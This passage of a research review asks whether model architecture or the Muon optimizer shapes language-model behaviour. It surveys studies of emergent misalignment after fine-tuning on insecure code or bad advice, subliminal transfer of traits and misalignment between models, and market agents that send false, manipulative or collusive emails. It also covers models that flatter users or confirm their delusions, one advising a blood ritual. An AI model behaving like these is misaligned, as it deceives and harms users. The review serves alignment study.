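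That explanation is uncertain too. Domingues and colleagues cite work in which a single very small LoRA correction was enough to misalign other models. The two most recent models in their test, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, had the smallest shifts, and Gemma-4-31B has no running memory. Newer post-training could have made both more resistant.

Qwen3.5-27B, which uses the same type of hybrid, provides better evidence against immunity. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that it became misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. In both this hybrid and ordinary transformers, test prompts whose internal vectors were farther from the average training prompt vector before fine-tuning tended to draw less harmful answers afterwards. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.86 for Qwen3.5, −0.84 for Gemma 3 and about −0.65 for both Olmo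 3.1 and Qwen2.5-Coder.

The data's format also had a large effect. Bad medical advice was much less harmful when rewritten as code with the same content, and insecure code was more harmful when rewritten as advice. Across all the models and datasets, the code format lowered the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average.

### Why the broad solution is easier to learn

A model that learns to give bad financial advice could, in principle, remain harmless on every other subject. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Soligo and colleagues (2026) found this narrow solution much harder to reach than general misalignment, by measures of efficiency and stability.

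A toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose harmfulness equals a + b·f, where a is a general tendency to give bad advice, b is an extra tendency that applies only to finance, and f is 1 for questions about finance and 0 for all others. Both a and b start at 0, and the training examples are all about finance and have a target harmfulness of 1. Every example changes a and b equally, so training ends with both at 0.5 instead of at the narrow solution, a = 0 and b = 1. The model is then half as harmful on unrelated questions as on finance. To stay harmless elsewhere, it would need training examples of good advice on other subjects.

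Gradient descent, simplified Adam and simplified Muon all reach this solution unless the strength of the topic signal, f, differs from 1. With f = 0.5 for finance, harmfulness on unrelated questions ends at 0.8 with gradient descent or Muon and at 0.67 with Adam. With f = 2, it ends at 0.2 with gradient descent or Muon and at 0.33 with Adam. In this model, the optimizer changes how much harm spreads, but some spreads in every case. An architecture could have a similar effect by representing the topic more or less clearly.

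If all gradient-trained networks share this inductive bias, using models with different designs offers little protection against it. If a hospital fine-tuned two models with very different attention layers on the same flawed medical records, both could start to give careless answers on other subjects. The amount of harm might differ, but the failures would have the same cause and could well occur together.

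Shared training data, rather than a shared inductive bias, could explain why so many models fail in this way. Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment through reinforcement learning, where the model receives only a score for each answer. They suggest that a score is enough because the model already represents a general kind of bad behaviour. In GPT-4o they found an internal feature for a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned ones. A model would learn such a persona from the villains and swindlers in its training text, so models trained on the same text could have it in common.

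Li and colleagues dispute the persona account. They found that harm declined with distance from the training data after fine-tuning, but did not consistently decline when they prompted models to act as if they were evil. Neither account requires a particular attention layer or optimizer. But every model in these experiments learned from similar web text, so the results can't separate the effect of shared data from that of a shared bias.

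It is also unclear whether different designs represent misalignment the same way. Syed extracted a misalignment direction from one model and translated it into another model's vectors. Subtracting the translated direction greatly reduced stray code in 6 of 12 pairings, but random directions of the same size worked about as well. Jiralerspong and Bricken had earlier translated a flattery direction from Llama to Qwen without comparing it to random directions, which weakens their evidence that the two models share a specific representation of flattery.

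Zhang and colleagues looked for a way to train a model on a narrow task without making it broadly harmful. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. Some lowered the rate smoothly, while others restarted it or raised and lowered it in cycles. A sudden increase in the rate can move a network from one low point in the loss to another, where the model might have been better aligned.

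Zhang and colleagues compared the runs in pairs to see whether one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other. The largest such advantage was small, and it kept shrinking as they tested more answers, as it would if it were noise. No run was clearly better aligned than another at equal or lower loss. The runs may all have ended at the same low point in the loss, or at different low points with the same alignment problem. The study varied the schedule but not the optimizer, so Muon might still produce a different result.

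### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Training data can also transmit a trait without mentioning it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They gave a model, the teacher, a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After filtering out anything related to owls, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the numbers. The student favoured owls too. Misalignment can pass the same way. Askin and colleagues found that misalignment reached the student even when the student wrote all the training text and the teacher only scored the student's words.

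Cloud and colleagues explained this by the starting point that teacher and student share. In outline, let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. For an input x, it changes the teacher's output by about J(x)Δ, where the matrix J(x) describes how the outputs respond to each weight. A student with the same starting weights has the same J(x). If it learns to match the teacher's outputs by gradient descent on the squared error, its first step is

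step = η · Σ J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ

where η is the learning rate and the sum runs over the training inputs. Multiplying this by the teacher's change gives

Δ · step = η · Σ |J(x)Δ|²

Because a sum of squares is never negative, the student moves partly in the teacher's direction, or at worst at right angles to it, even if no input is related to owls. If the student starts from different weights, its J(x) is different and the terms are no longer squares. The student is then not guaranteed to move towards the teacher, even if the two networks have the same architecture.

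In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much each shared property matters. They used number sequences to pass a preference for an animal between small Pythia and OLMo models, over a wide range of training settings. In the table, a run is a success if the student gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did. The gain is the typical increase in that probability among successful runs.

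| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B | 14% | 2.5 |

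Most of the effect disappears when the models don't start from the same weights, and whether their architectures also differ then matters little. Two separately trained Pythia models of the same design transmitted about as little as a Pythia and an OLMo model. Two products fine-tuned from one open model are therefore much more susceptible to each other's hidden traits than two separately trained models, even if the latter both use DeepSeek's attention and mixture-of-experts designs.

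Transfer doesn't require shared weights, since some occurred in every condition. Part of the signal can be as simple as how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only those frequencies. These still reproduced 40% to 92% of the effect when teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

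Transfer between different models was also common when the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next word. It occurred in 26 of 30 pairs, including pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models. Those probabilities can show the preference more directly. In a related test with the smaller Pythia as teacher and the larger one as student, removing the animals' names from the comparison eliminated almost all of the effect.

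A preference for owls is also very different from dishonesty. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that these experiments can't show whether the student has acquired the teacher's preference or only the concept of an owl. That objection applies less to the experiments on misalignment, but Askin and colleagues always started teacher and student from the same model.

### Rankings of released models

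*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, January 2026) ranked 32 models from 13 families by how well they resisted harmful requests. The three safest were gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and gpt-oss-120b, all mixture-of-experts models. But the ranked models also differ in laboratory, date and safety training, so the ranking can't show that the mixture-of-experts design made these three safer. Li and colleagues call the effect of architecture unclear.

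Knowing a model's developer also helps little in predicting its behaviour, according to *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026). In a simulated market, researchers measured the share of AI agents' emails that contained false claims, manipulation or proposals to collude. The rates had a standard deviation of 10.0 points between models from the same developer, but 2.2 points between the developers' averages. With three to five models per developer, chance alone would give those averages a standard deviation of about 5 points. The data therefore show no sign of a developer effect, but they can't isolate the effect of architecture, which most of these companies keep secret.

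### Optimizers and dispositions

No published experiment appears to compare Muon with Adam on flattery, honesty or refusal. Qu and colleagues measured task performance and forgetting, and Ruan and colleagues measured how well features survive corrupted inputs and transfer to new tasks. *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) compares Muon and AdamW on long tasks with rare rewards, and finds that agents trained with Muon at a high learning rate succeed more often late in training. An agent could improve its success rate by becoming more honest or by cheating, so the success rate doesn't measure its disposition.

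The closest evidence comes from experiments on subliminal learning, which test whether a student model picks up a preference. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) varied only the student's optimizer, comparing Adam, its relative RMSProp and plain SGD. It suggests that transfer needs an optimizer that scales each weight's step separately, as Adam does. Tang and colleagues disagree, because the preference also transferred with SGD once they set a much higher learning rate. An apparent effect of the optimizer on a trait can therefore result from poor tuning, which may also explain some reported drawbacks of switching between AdamW and Muon.

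If a laboratory released two models that differed only in their pretraining optimizer, like the pair Moonshot trained for Moonlight, researchers could test the optimizer's effect directly by fine-tuning both on the same bad data and comparing the results. This would take fairly little compute. If results varied between seeds as much as Schreiber and Goldstein observed, researchers would need about eight runs per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference on the ten-point scale. Fine-tuning on insecure code might have no effect on models that small, but fine-tuning on bad advice has misaligned others with 7 to 14 billion parameters. A difference within one pair could still come from chance in pretraining, so a firm answer would require several pretrained models per optimizer.

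## Do deployed models with unusual designs behave unusually?

Soon after Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, users remarked that it wrote and argued differently from other assistants, and some credited its optimizer, Muon. Zvi Mowshowitz's collection of early reactions, *Kimi K2*, quotes a user asking "What's the main reason why it's so good? Muon?" Kellogg wrote in *Optimizers are more important than we thought* that "K2 really is different" because of both its optimizer and its post-training.

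Kellogg's evidence was the paper by Pascanu and colleagues, but its forgetting experiments used small classifiers of handwritten digits, which don't generate text and so can't show a style of writing or arguing. Evidence for the claim would have to come from K2 and other large models trained with Muon.

### How Kimi responds to a deluded user

Researchers have measured K2's response to delusional users better than any other part of its manner. In *AI-induced psychosis*, Chung, Liu and colleagues repeated an earlier investigation by Tim Hua. They had xAI's Grok-3 play nine users with delusions, such as persecution or grandeur, for twelve turns each, and GPT-4o graded the replies. Kimi-K2-Thinking, the reasoning version of K2, confirmed the delusions less than GPT-5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 did, though all four confirmed some.

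R1 is a useful comparison because its architecture is nearly the same as K2's. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, and Moonshot based K2 on V3's design. R1 and K2 both have 61 layers, MLA, one shared expert and eight routed experts per token. K2 has more routed experts in total (384 against 256) and half as many attention heads.

Yet a version of R1 had the lowest safety score on Spiral-Bench, a similar test by the AI researcher Sam Paech. It scored 22.4 out of 100, while GPT-5 led with 87, according to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*. One of R1's replies told the user to prick a finger and smear a drop of blood on a tuning fork. K2, the safest model in the other test, shares most of its architecture with R1, so architecture is unlikely to explain K2's firmness. The Muon optimizer could still explain it, since DeepSeek trained V3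 with AdamW, but the two companies' data and post-training also differed.

Spiral-Bench also shows how much a model's manner depends on its instructions. Paech used K2 to play the user, a trusting "seeker" who chases conspiracy theories or becomes manic over 20 turns. K2 can therefore voice delusions in one role even though, with the same weights, it resists them by default as an assistant, a role that developers shape mainly in post-training.

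A prompt can also change how firmly an assistant responds. When Chung and colleagues inserted periodic reality checks into conversations with GPT-4o, its average rating for confirming delusions fell from 1.95 to 1.04, with no change to its weights. Graders are another source of error. GPT-5 ranked first on Spiral-Bench, which it also judged. Kim and colleagues found in multiple-choice tests that a model used as a judge overrates less accurate models, especially ones from its own company, because it shares some of their mistakes.

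Scripted users may not behave like real ones. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) instead replayed 589 conversation histories from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. It compared GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen models, but not Kimi. GPT-5.4 showed more delusional behaviour when it received more of the earlier conversation, so a twelve-turn test of Kimi could miss such failures. Kimi K3's running memory and DeepSeek's sparse attention also differ most from ordinary attention in long conversations.

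K2 is much less distinctive on political questions. The US standards agency NIST measured how often models' answers agree with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese, the same as a version of DeepSeek-R1, and 7% in English. Both models' developers work under the same Chinese censorship rules, which is a likelier reason for the match than the models' shared attention design. Architecture and optimizer can't explain the difference between languages on their own, because it occurs within a single model.

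### What Moonshot rewarded

Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2*, gives a more direct explanation of the model's manner. For tasks with no checkable answer, such as creative writing, Moonshot had K2 write several responses and judge them in pairs against written rubrics. Reinforcement learning made the preferred responses more likely.

One rubric forbids opening with a compliment to the user or the question, such as "Good question!" Another forbids explaining why the response is good. A broader one penalizes unwarranted flattery and comments about the conversation itself. A fourth rewards short answers that commit to a single choice when the user asks for one. These rules describe much of what users noticed. Breunig (2025), in *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better*, credits this method for the quality of K2's writing.

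The training formula shows how strongly such a rule can act. For each prompt, Moonshot minimizes the average over the sampled responses of

(r − r̄ − τ · log(p_new / p_old))²

where r is the response's reward, r̄ is the average reward for that prompt, and p_old and p_new are the response's probabilities before and after the update. The number τ controls how far the probabilities may move. The expression is zero when p_new is e^((r − r̄)/τ) times p_old. Suppose a plain answer earns 1, an answer that opens with praise earns 0, and τ is 0.5. Training then pushes the plain answer to become e^(1/0.5), or about 7.4, times as likely relative to the other. A few rounds of this could nearly eliminate a habit of praising the user.

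The rubrics also discourage hedges such as "I might be wrong". Moonshot acknowledges that K2 may therefore sound more certain than it should. A user who objects to an answer and gets an unhedged reply could easily think K2 is willing to argue, when it may only be overconfident.

K2 judged its own responses during training, which could have strengthened its quirks. Moonshot first trained K2 to judge using a mixture of public and in-house preference data, then let it weigh most of the rubrics against its own preferences. If K2 already favoured certain kinds of sentences, it could have rewarded itself for writing more of them. Moonshot kept correcting the judge with tasks whose answers can be checked, but those tasks probably teach it little about style. Moonshot also penalized responses that exceeded a length limit, which favours terse writing.

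K2's pretraining text was unusual too. Moonshot had a language model rewrite factual documents in varied styles and from different perspectives, and turn mathematical documents into something like study notes. In a trial on an early version of K2, training once on each of ten rewrites gave 28.9% accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, compared with 23.8% for training ten times on the original text. In the larger collections, Moonshot rewrote each text at most twice. The rewrites were meant to teach facts, and the trial measured only factual accuracy, but training on text rewritten by a language model could plausibly also affect how K2 writes.

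Muon may still have contributed, because Moonshot used it in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as in pretraining. It could have made K2 learn the rubrics faster or apply them more broadly. But the direction of the change came from the reward, and a rubric that favoured compliments would presumably have made K2 more flattering, even with Muon. Measuring Muon's effect would require training a second K2 with AdamW on the same data and rubrics.

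### Did other Muon models become more like Kimi?

Later releases allow an easier test. If Muon gave K2 its manner, Kimi models should have kept that manner for as long as Moonshot used Muon. DeepSeek's models should have moved towards it with V4, the first DeepSeek trained with Muon, and Zhipu's GLM models trained with Muon should resemble Kimi too.

Kimi's manner seems to have changed with its next major version, K2.5. Mead (2026), in the newsletter *Kimi K2.5*, wrote that the distinctive personality had "been degraded a bit". A user quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's post of the same title called the writing and personality "Gemini-ish". These are only impressions, but they count against a simple link between the optimizer and the model's manner. According to Kimi's own page on the model, K2.5 is K2 with further pretraining on about 15 trillion tokens of text and images, nearly as many as K2 had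 originally. The data therefore changed a great deal, but K2.5 still started from the weights that Muon had trained.

K2's overconfidence also seems to have been correctable. *Kimi K2.6 Matches Open Qwen3.6 Max and DeepSeek V4* reports hallucination rates from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, instead of declining or admitting ignorance, when it fails to answer correctly. It fell sharply between neighbouring versions, from 64.6% for K2.5 to 39.3% for K2.6, which is close to the 36.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

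*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) measures behaviour more broadly, scoring each model on six factors that each summarize several behaviours that tend to vary together. The table shows the distance between models, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences in their factor scores. K2 here is the September 2025 version.

| Pair of models | Distance |
|---|---|
| K2 and GLM-4.6 | 0.5 |
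| K2 and K2 Thinking | 0.6 |
| K2 and K2.5 | 2.9 |
| K2 and K3 | 3.6 |
| GLM-4.6 and GLM-5.2 | 3.3 |
| K3 and GLM-5.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 5.0 |

K2 is as close to Zhipu's GLM-4.6 as it is to its own reasoning version. Zhipu had adopted Muon by then, so we would expect this similarity if Muon affected behavior, but we would also expect it from similar data and post-training. Moonshot trained both K2 and K3 with Muon, yet K2 is seven times as far from K3 as from GLM-4.6. These distances are only a rough guide because they weight all six factors equally, and they describe how models act as agents more than how they write.

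Most of the change within each family is in one factor, whose score fell by 3.3 from K2 to K3 and by 3.0 from GLM-4.6 to GLM-5.2. Neither company switched optimizers in that time, so something else must have caused both drops. Developers may have changed their post-training in similar ways as they competed to build better agents.

This shared drift complicates any before-and-after comparison of DeepSeek. Suppose DeepSeek's score on the same factor also fell by about 3 between V3 and V4. An observer might credit Muon, although Kimi and GLM changed just as much without a switch. A fairer estimate subtracts the change at a laboratory that kept AdamW throughout:

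Muon's effect = (DeepSeek after − DeepSeek before) − (AdamW laboratory after − before)

Even this subtraction would be unreliable, because it removes only changes that the two laboratories have in common, and DeepSeek changed much more than the optimizer. V4 also introduced compressed attention, four parallel streams between layers, new training data and new post-training.

Comparisons made after the switch give mixed results. *Chinese Frontier Model Benchmarks (Jun 2026)* (2026), an unsigned compilation, gives Kimi K2.6 a creative writing rating of 1,782. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.1 have ratings of 1,570 and 1,645, but it is unclear from the table which rating belongs to which model. On the usual scale for such ratings, K2.6 would win about 77% of comparisons with the lower-rated model and 69% with the other. Kimi therefore still had a clear lead in creative writing a year after K2, when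 all three developers were using Muon. However, the ratings measure writing quality, and two models with very different styles could have equal ratings.

The evidence on flattery is more favourable to the Muon claim. *FIGS* (2026) tests models for flattery on 390 samples and judges another 110 by separate rules to avoid penalizing empathy. It runs each model with an ordinary prompt and with one that stresses facts. In every model, the factual prompt led to fewer breaches of the flattery rules but more breaches of two of the other rules. The table shows how many of the 110 answers received the first of four grades. That number fell for every model when the prompt stressed facts.

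| Model | Ordinary prompt | Factual prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 105 | 100 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 104 | 99 |
| GLM 5.3 | 104 | 101 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 107 | 95 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 109 | 93 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 109 | 82 |
| Grok 4.6 | 81 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 104 | 64 |

With the ordinary prompt, Kimi K3 is almost indistinguishable from DeepSeek, GLM and Gemini. With the factual prompt, the three Chinese models lose 3 to 5 answers, while the Western models lose 12 to 40. The Chinese models have very different attention layers, so architecture probably doesn't explain their similarity. Moonshot and DeepSeek trained their models with Muon, and Zhipu probably did too.

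A Muon effect would produce that pattern, but the three models also have other things in common. Their developers draw on much of the same Chinese text and study each other's published methods. The Western companies keep their optimizers secret, so some of them may use Muon as well. The gap between Claude and the Chinese models is small enough to be chance. The table also partly measures how strongly a model reacts to a change of prompt, which is a different trait from the bluntness that users noticed in K2.

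### Do models with the same design make the same mistakes?

Shared mistakes matter more than differences in manner to a hospital that checks one model against another. The study of wrong answers by Kim and colleagues offers a closer look at the role of architecture. For all 60,726 pairs among 349 open models, they measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. They then fitted a regression to this rate to estimate the contribution of each factor while holding the others fixed.

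When two models of average accuracy had different developers and architectures, they agreed on about 39.8% of their shared errors. Sharing an architecture added 7.6 percentage points to that rate, and sharing a developer added 6.6. Pairs in which both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 5 points more often.

If models chose randomly among the wrong options, they would agree only 12.7% of the time. Two average models with the same architecture but different developers agree about 35 percentage points more often than that, and different architectures would reduce this excess by only about a fifth. Some of the remaining excess may come from the questions, because models of any design, like people, are more likely to choose a wrong option that seems plausible.

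Even the 7.6 points may overstate the role of architecture, because controlling for developer doesn't remove the effect of a shared pretrained ancestor. Kim and colleagues included up to five models from each individual who had fine-tuned someone else's model. Two hobbyists who each fine-tuned the same Llama model would count as different developers with the same architecture.

Common ancestry could produce almost exactly the observed difference even if architecture has no effect. Suppose that unrelated models agree on 40% of their shared errors and that models with a common pretrained ancestor agree on 70%. If a quarter of the same-architecture pairs have such an ancestor, their average is 0.25 × 70 + 0.75 × 40 = 47.5%, which is 7.5 points above the unrelated pairs. The figures of 70% and a quarter are invented, but neither is extreme. In a smaller set of 71 models, two Llama models, one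 of which Meta had extended to read images, agreed on 97% of their shared errors.

Some models may share origins that aren't public. In the same smaller set, Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. A customer who used one to check the other would have gained almost nothing, even though the models came from different suppliers.

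The regression also includes a term for whether each model is a mixture of experts, the only main Chinese design feature it covers. The estimates were 0.06 points for one model in the pair and 0.5 for the other, and neither was statistically significant. So mixture-of-experts models agree with other models in general about as often as models without experts do. The regression doesn't show whether two mixture-of-experts models agree especially often with each other, because it has no term for pairs in which both have experts. The study also predates Kimi K2 and DeepSeek's sparse attention.

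Other work from 2025 compares how similar models are but doesn't isolate architecture either. According to Kim and colleagues, *Great Models Think Alike*, by Goel and colleagues, adjusts for accuracy and compares the probabilities that models give to each option. It also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Wenger and Kenett found that on creative tasks, different models' responses resemble each other much more than different people's do. Kimi's manner may therefore stand out among language models even though they all write similarly by human standards.

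A better test of architecture would use models that different companies had pretrained separately. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 have nearly the same design, while MiniMax-01 uses mostly linear attention. If, after adjusting for accuracy, K2 and V3 shared more wrong answers with each other than either did with MiniMax-01, their common architecture would be a plausible reason. With only three models, the result could still come from chance similarities in training data, so the comparison would need several such groups. All three have open weights, so the test would only require running them on questions with known answers.
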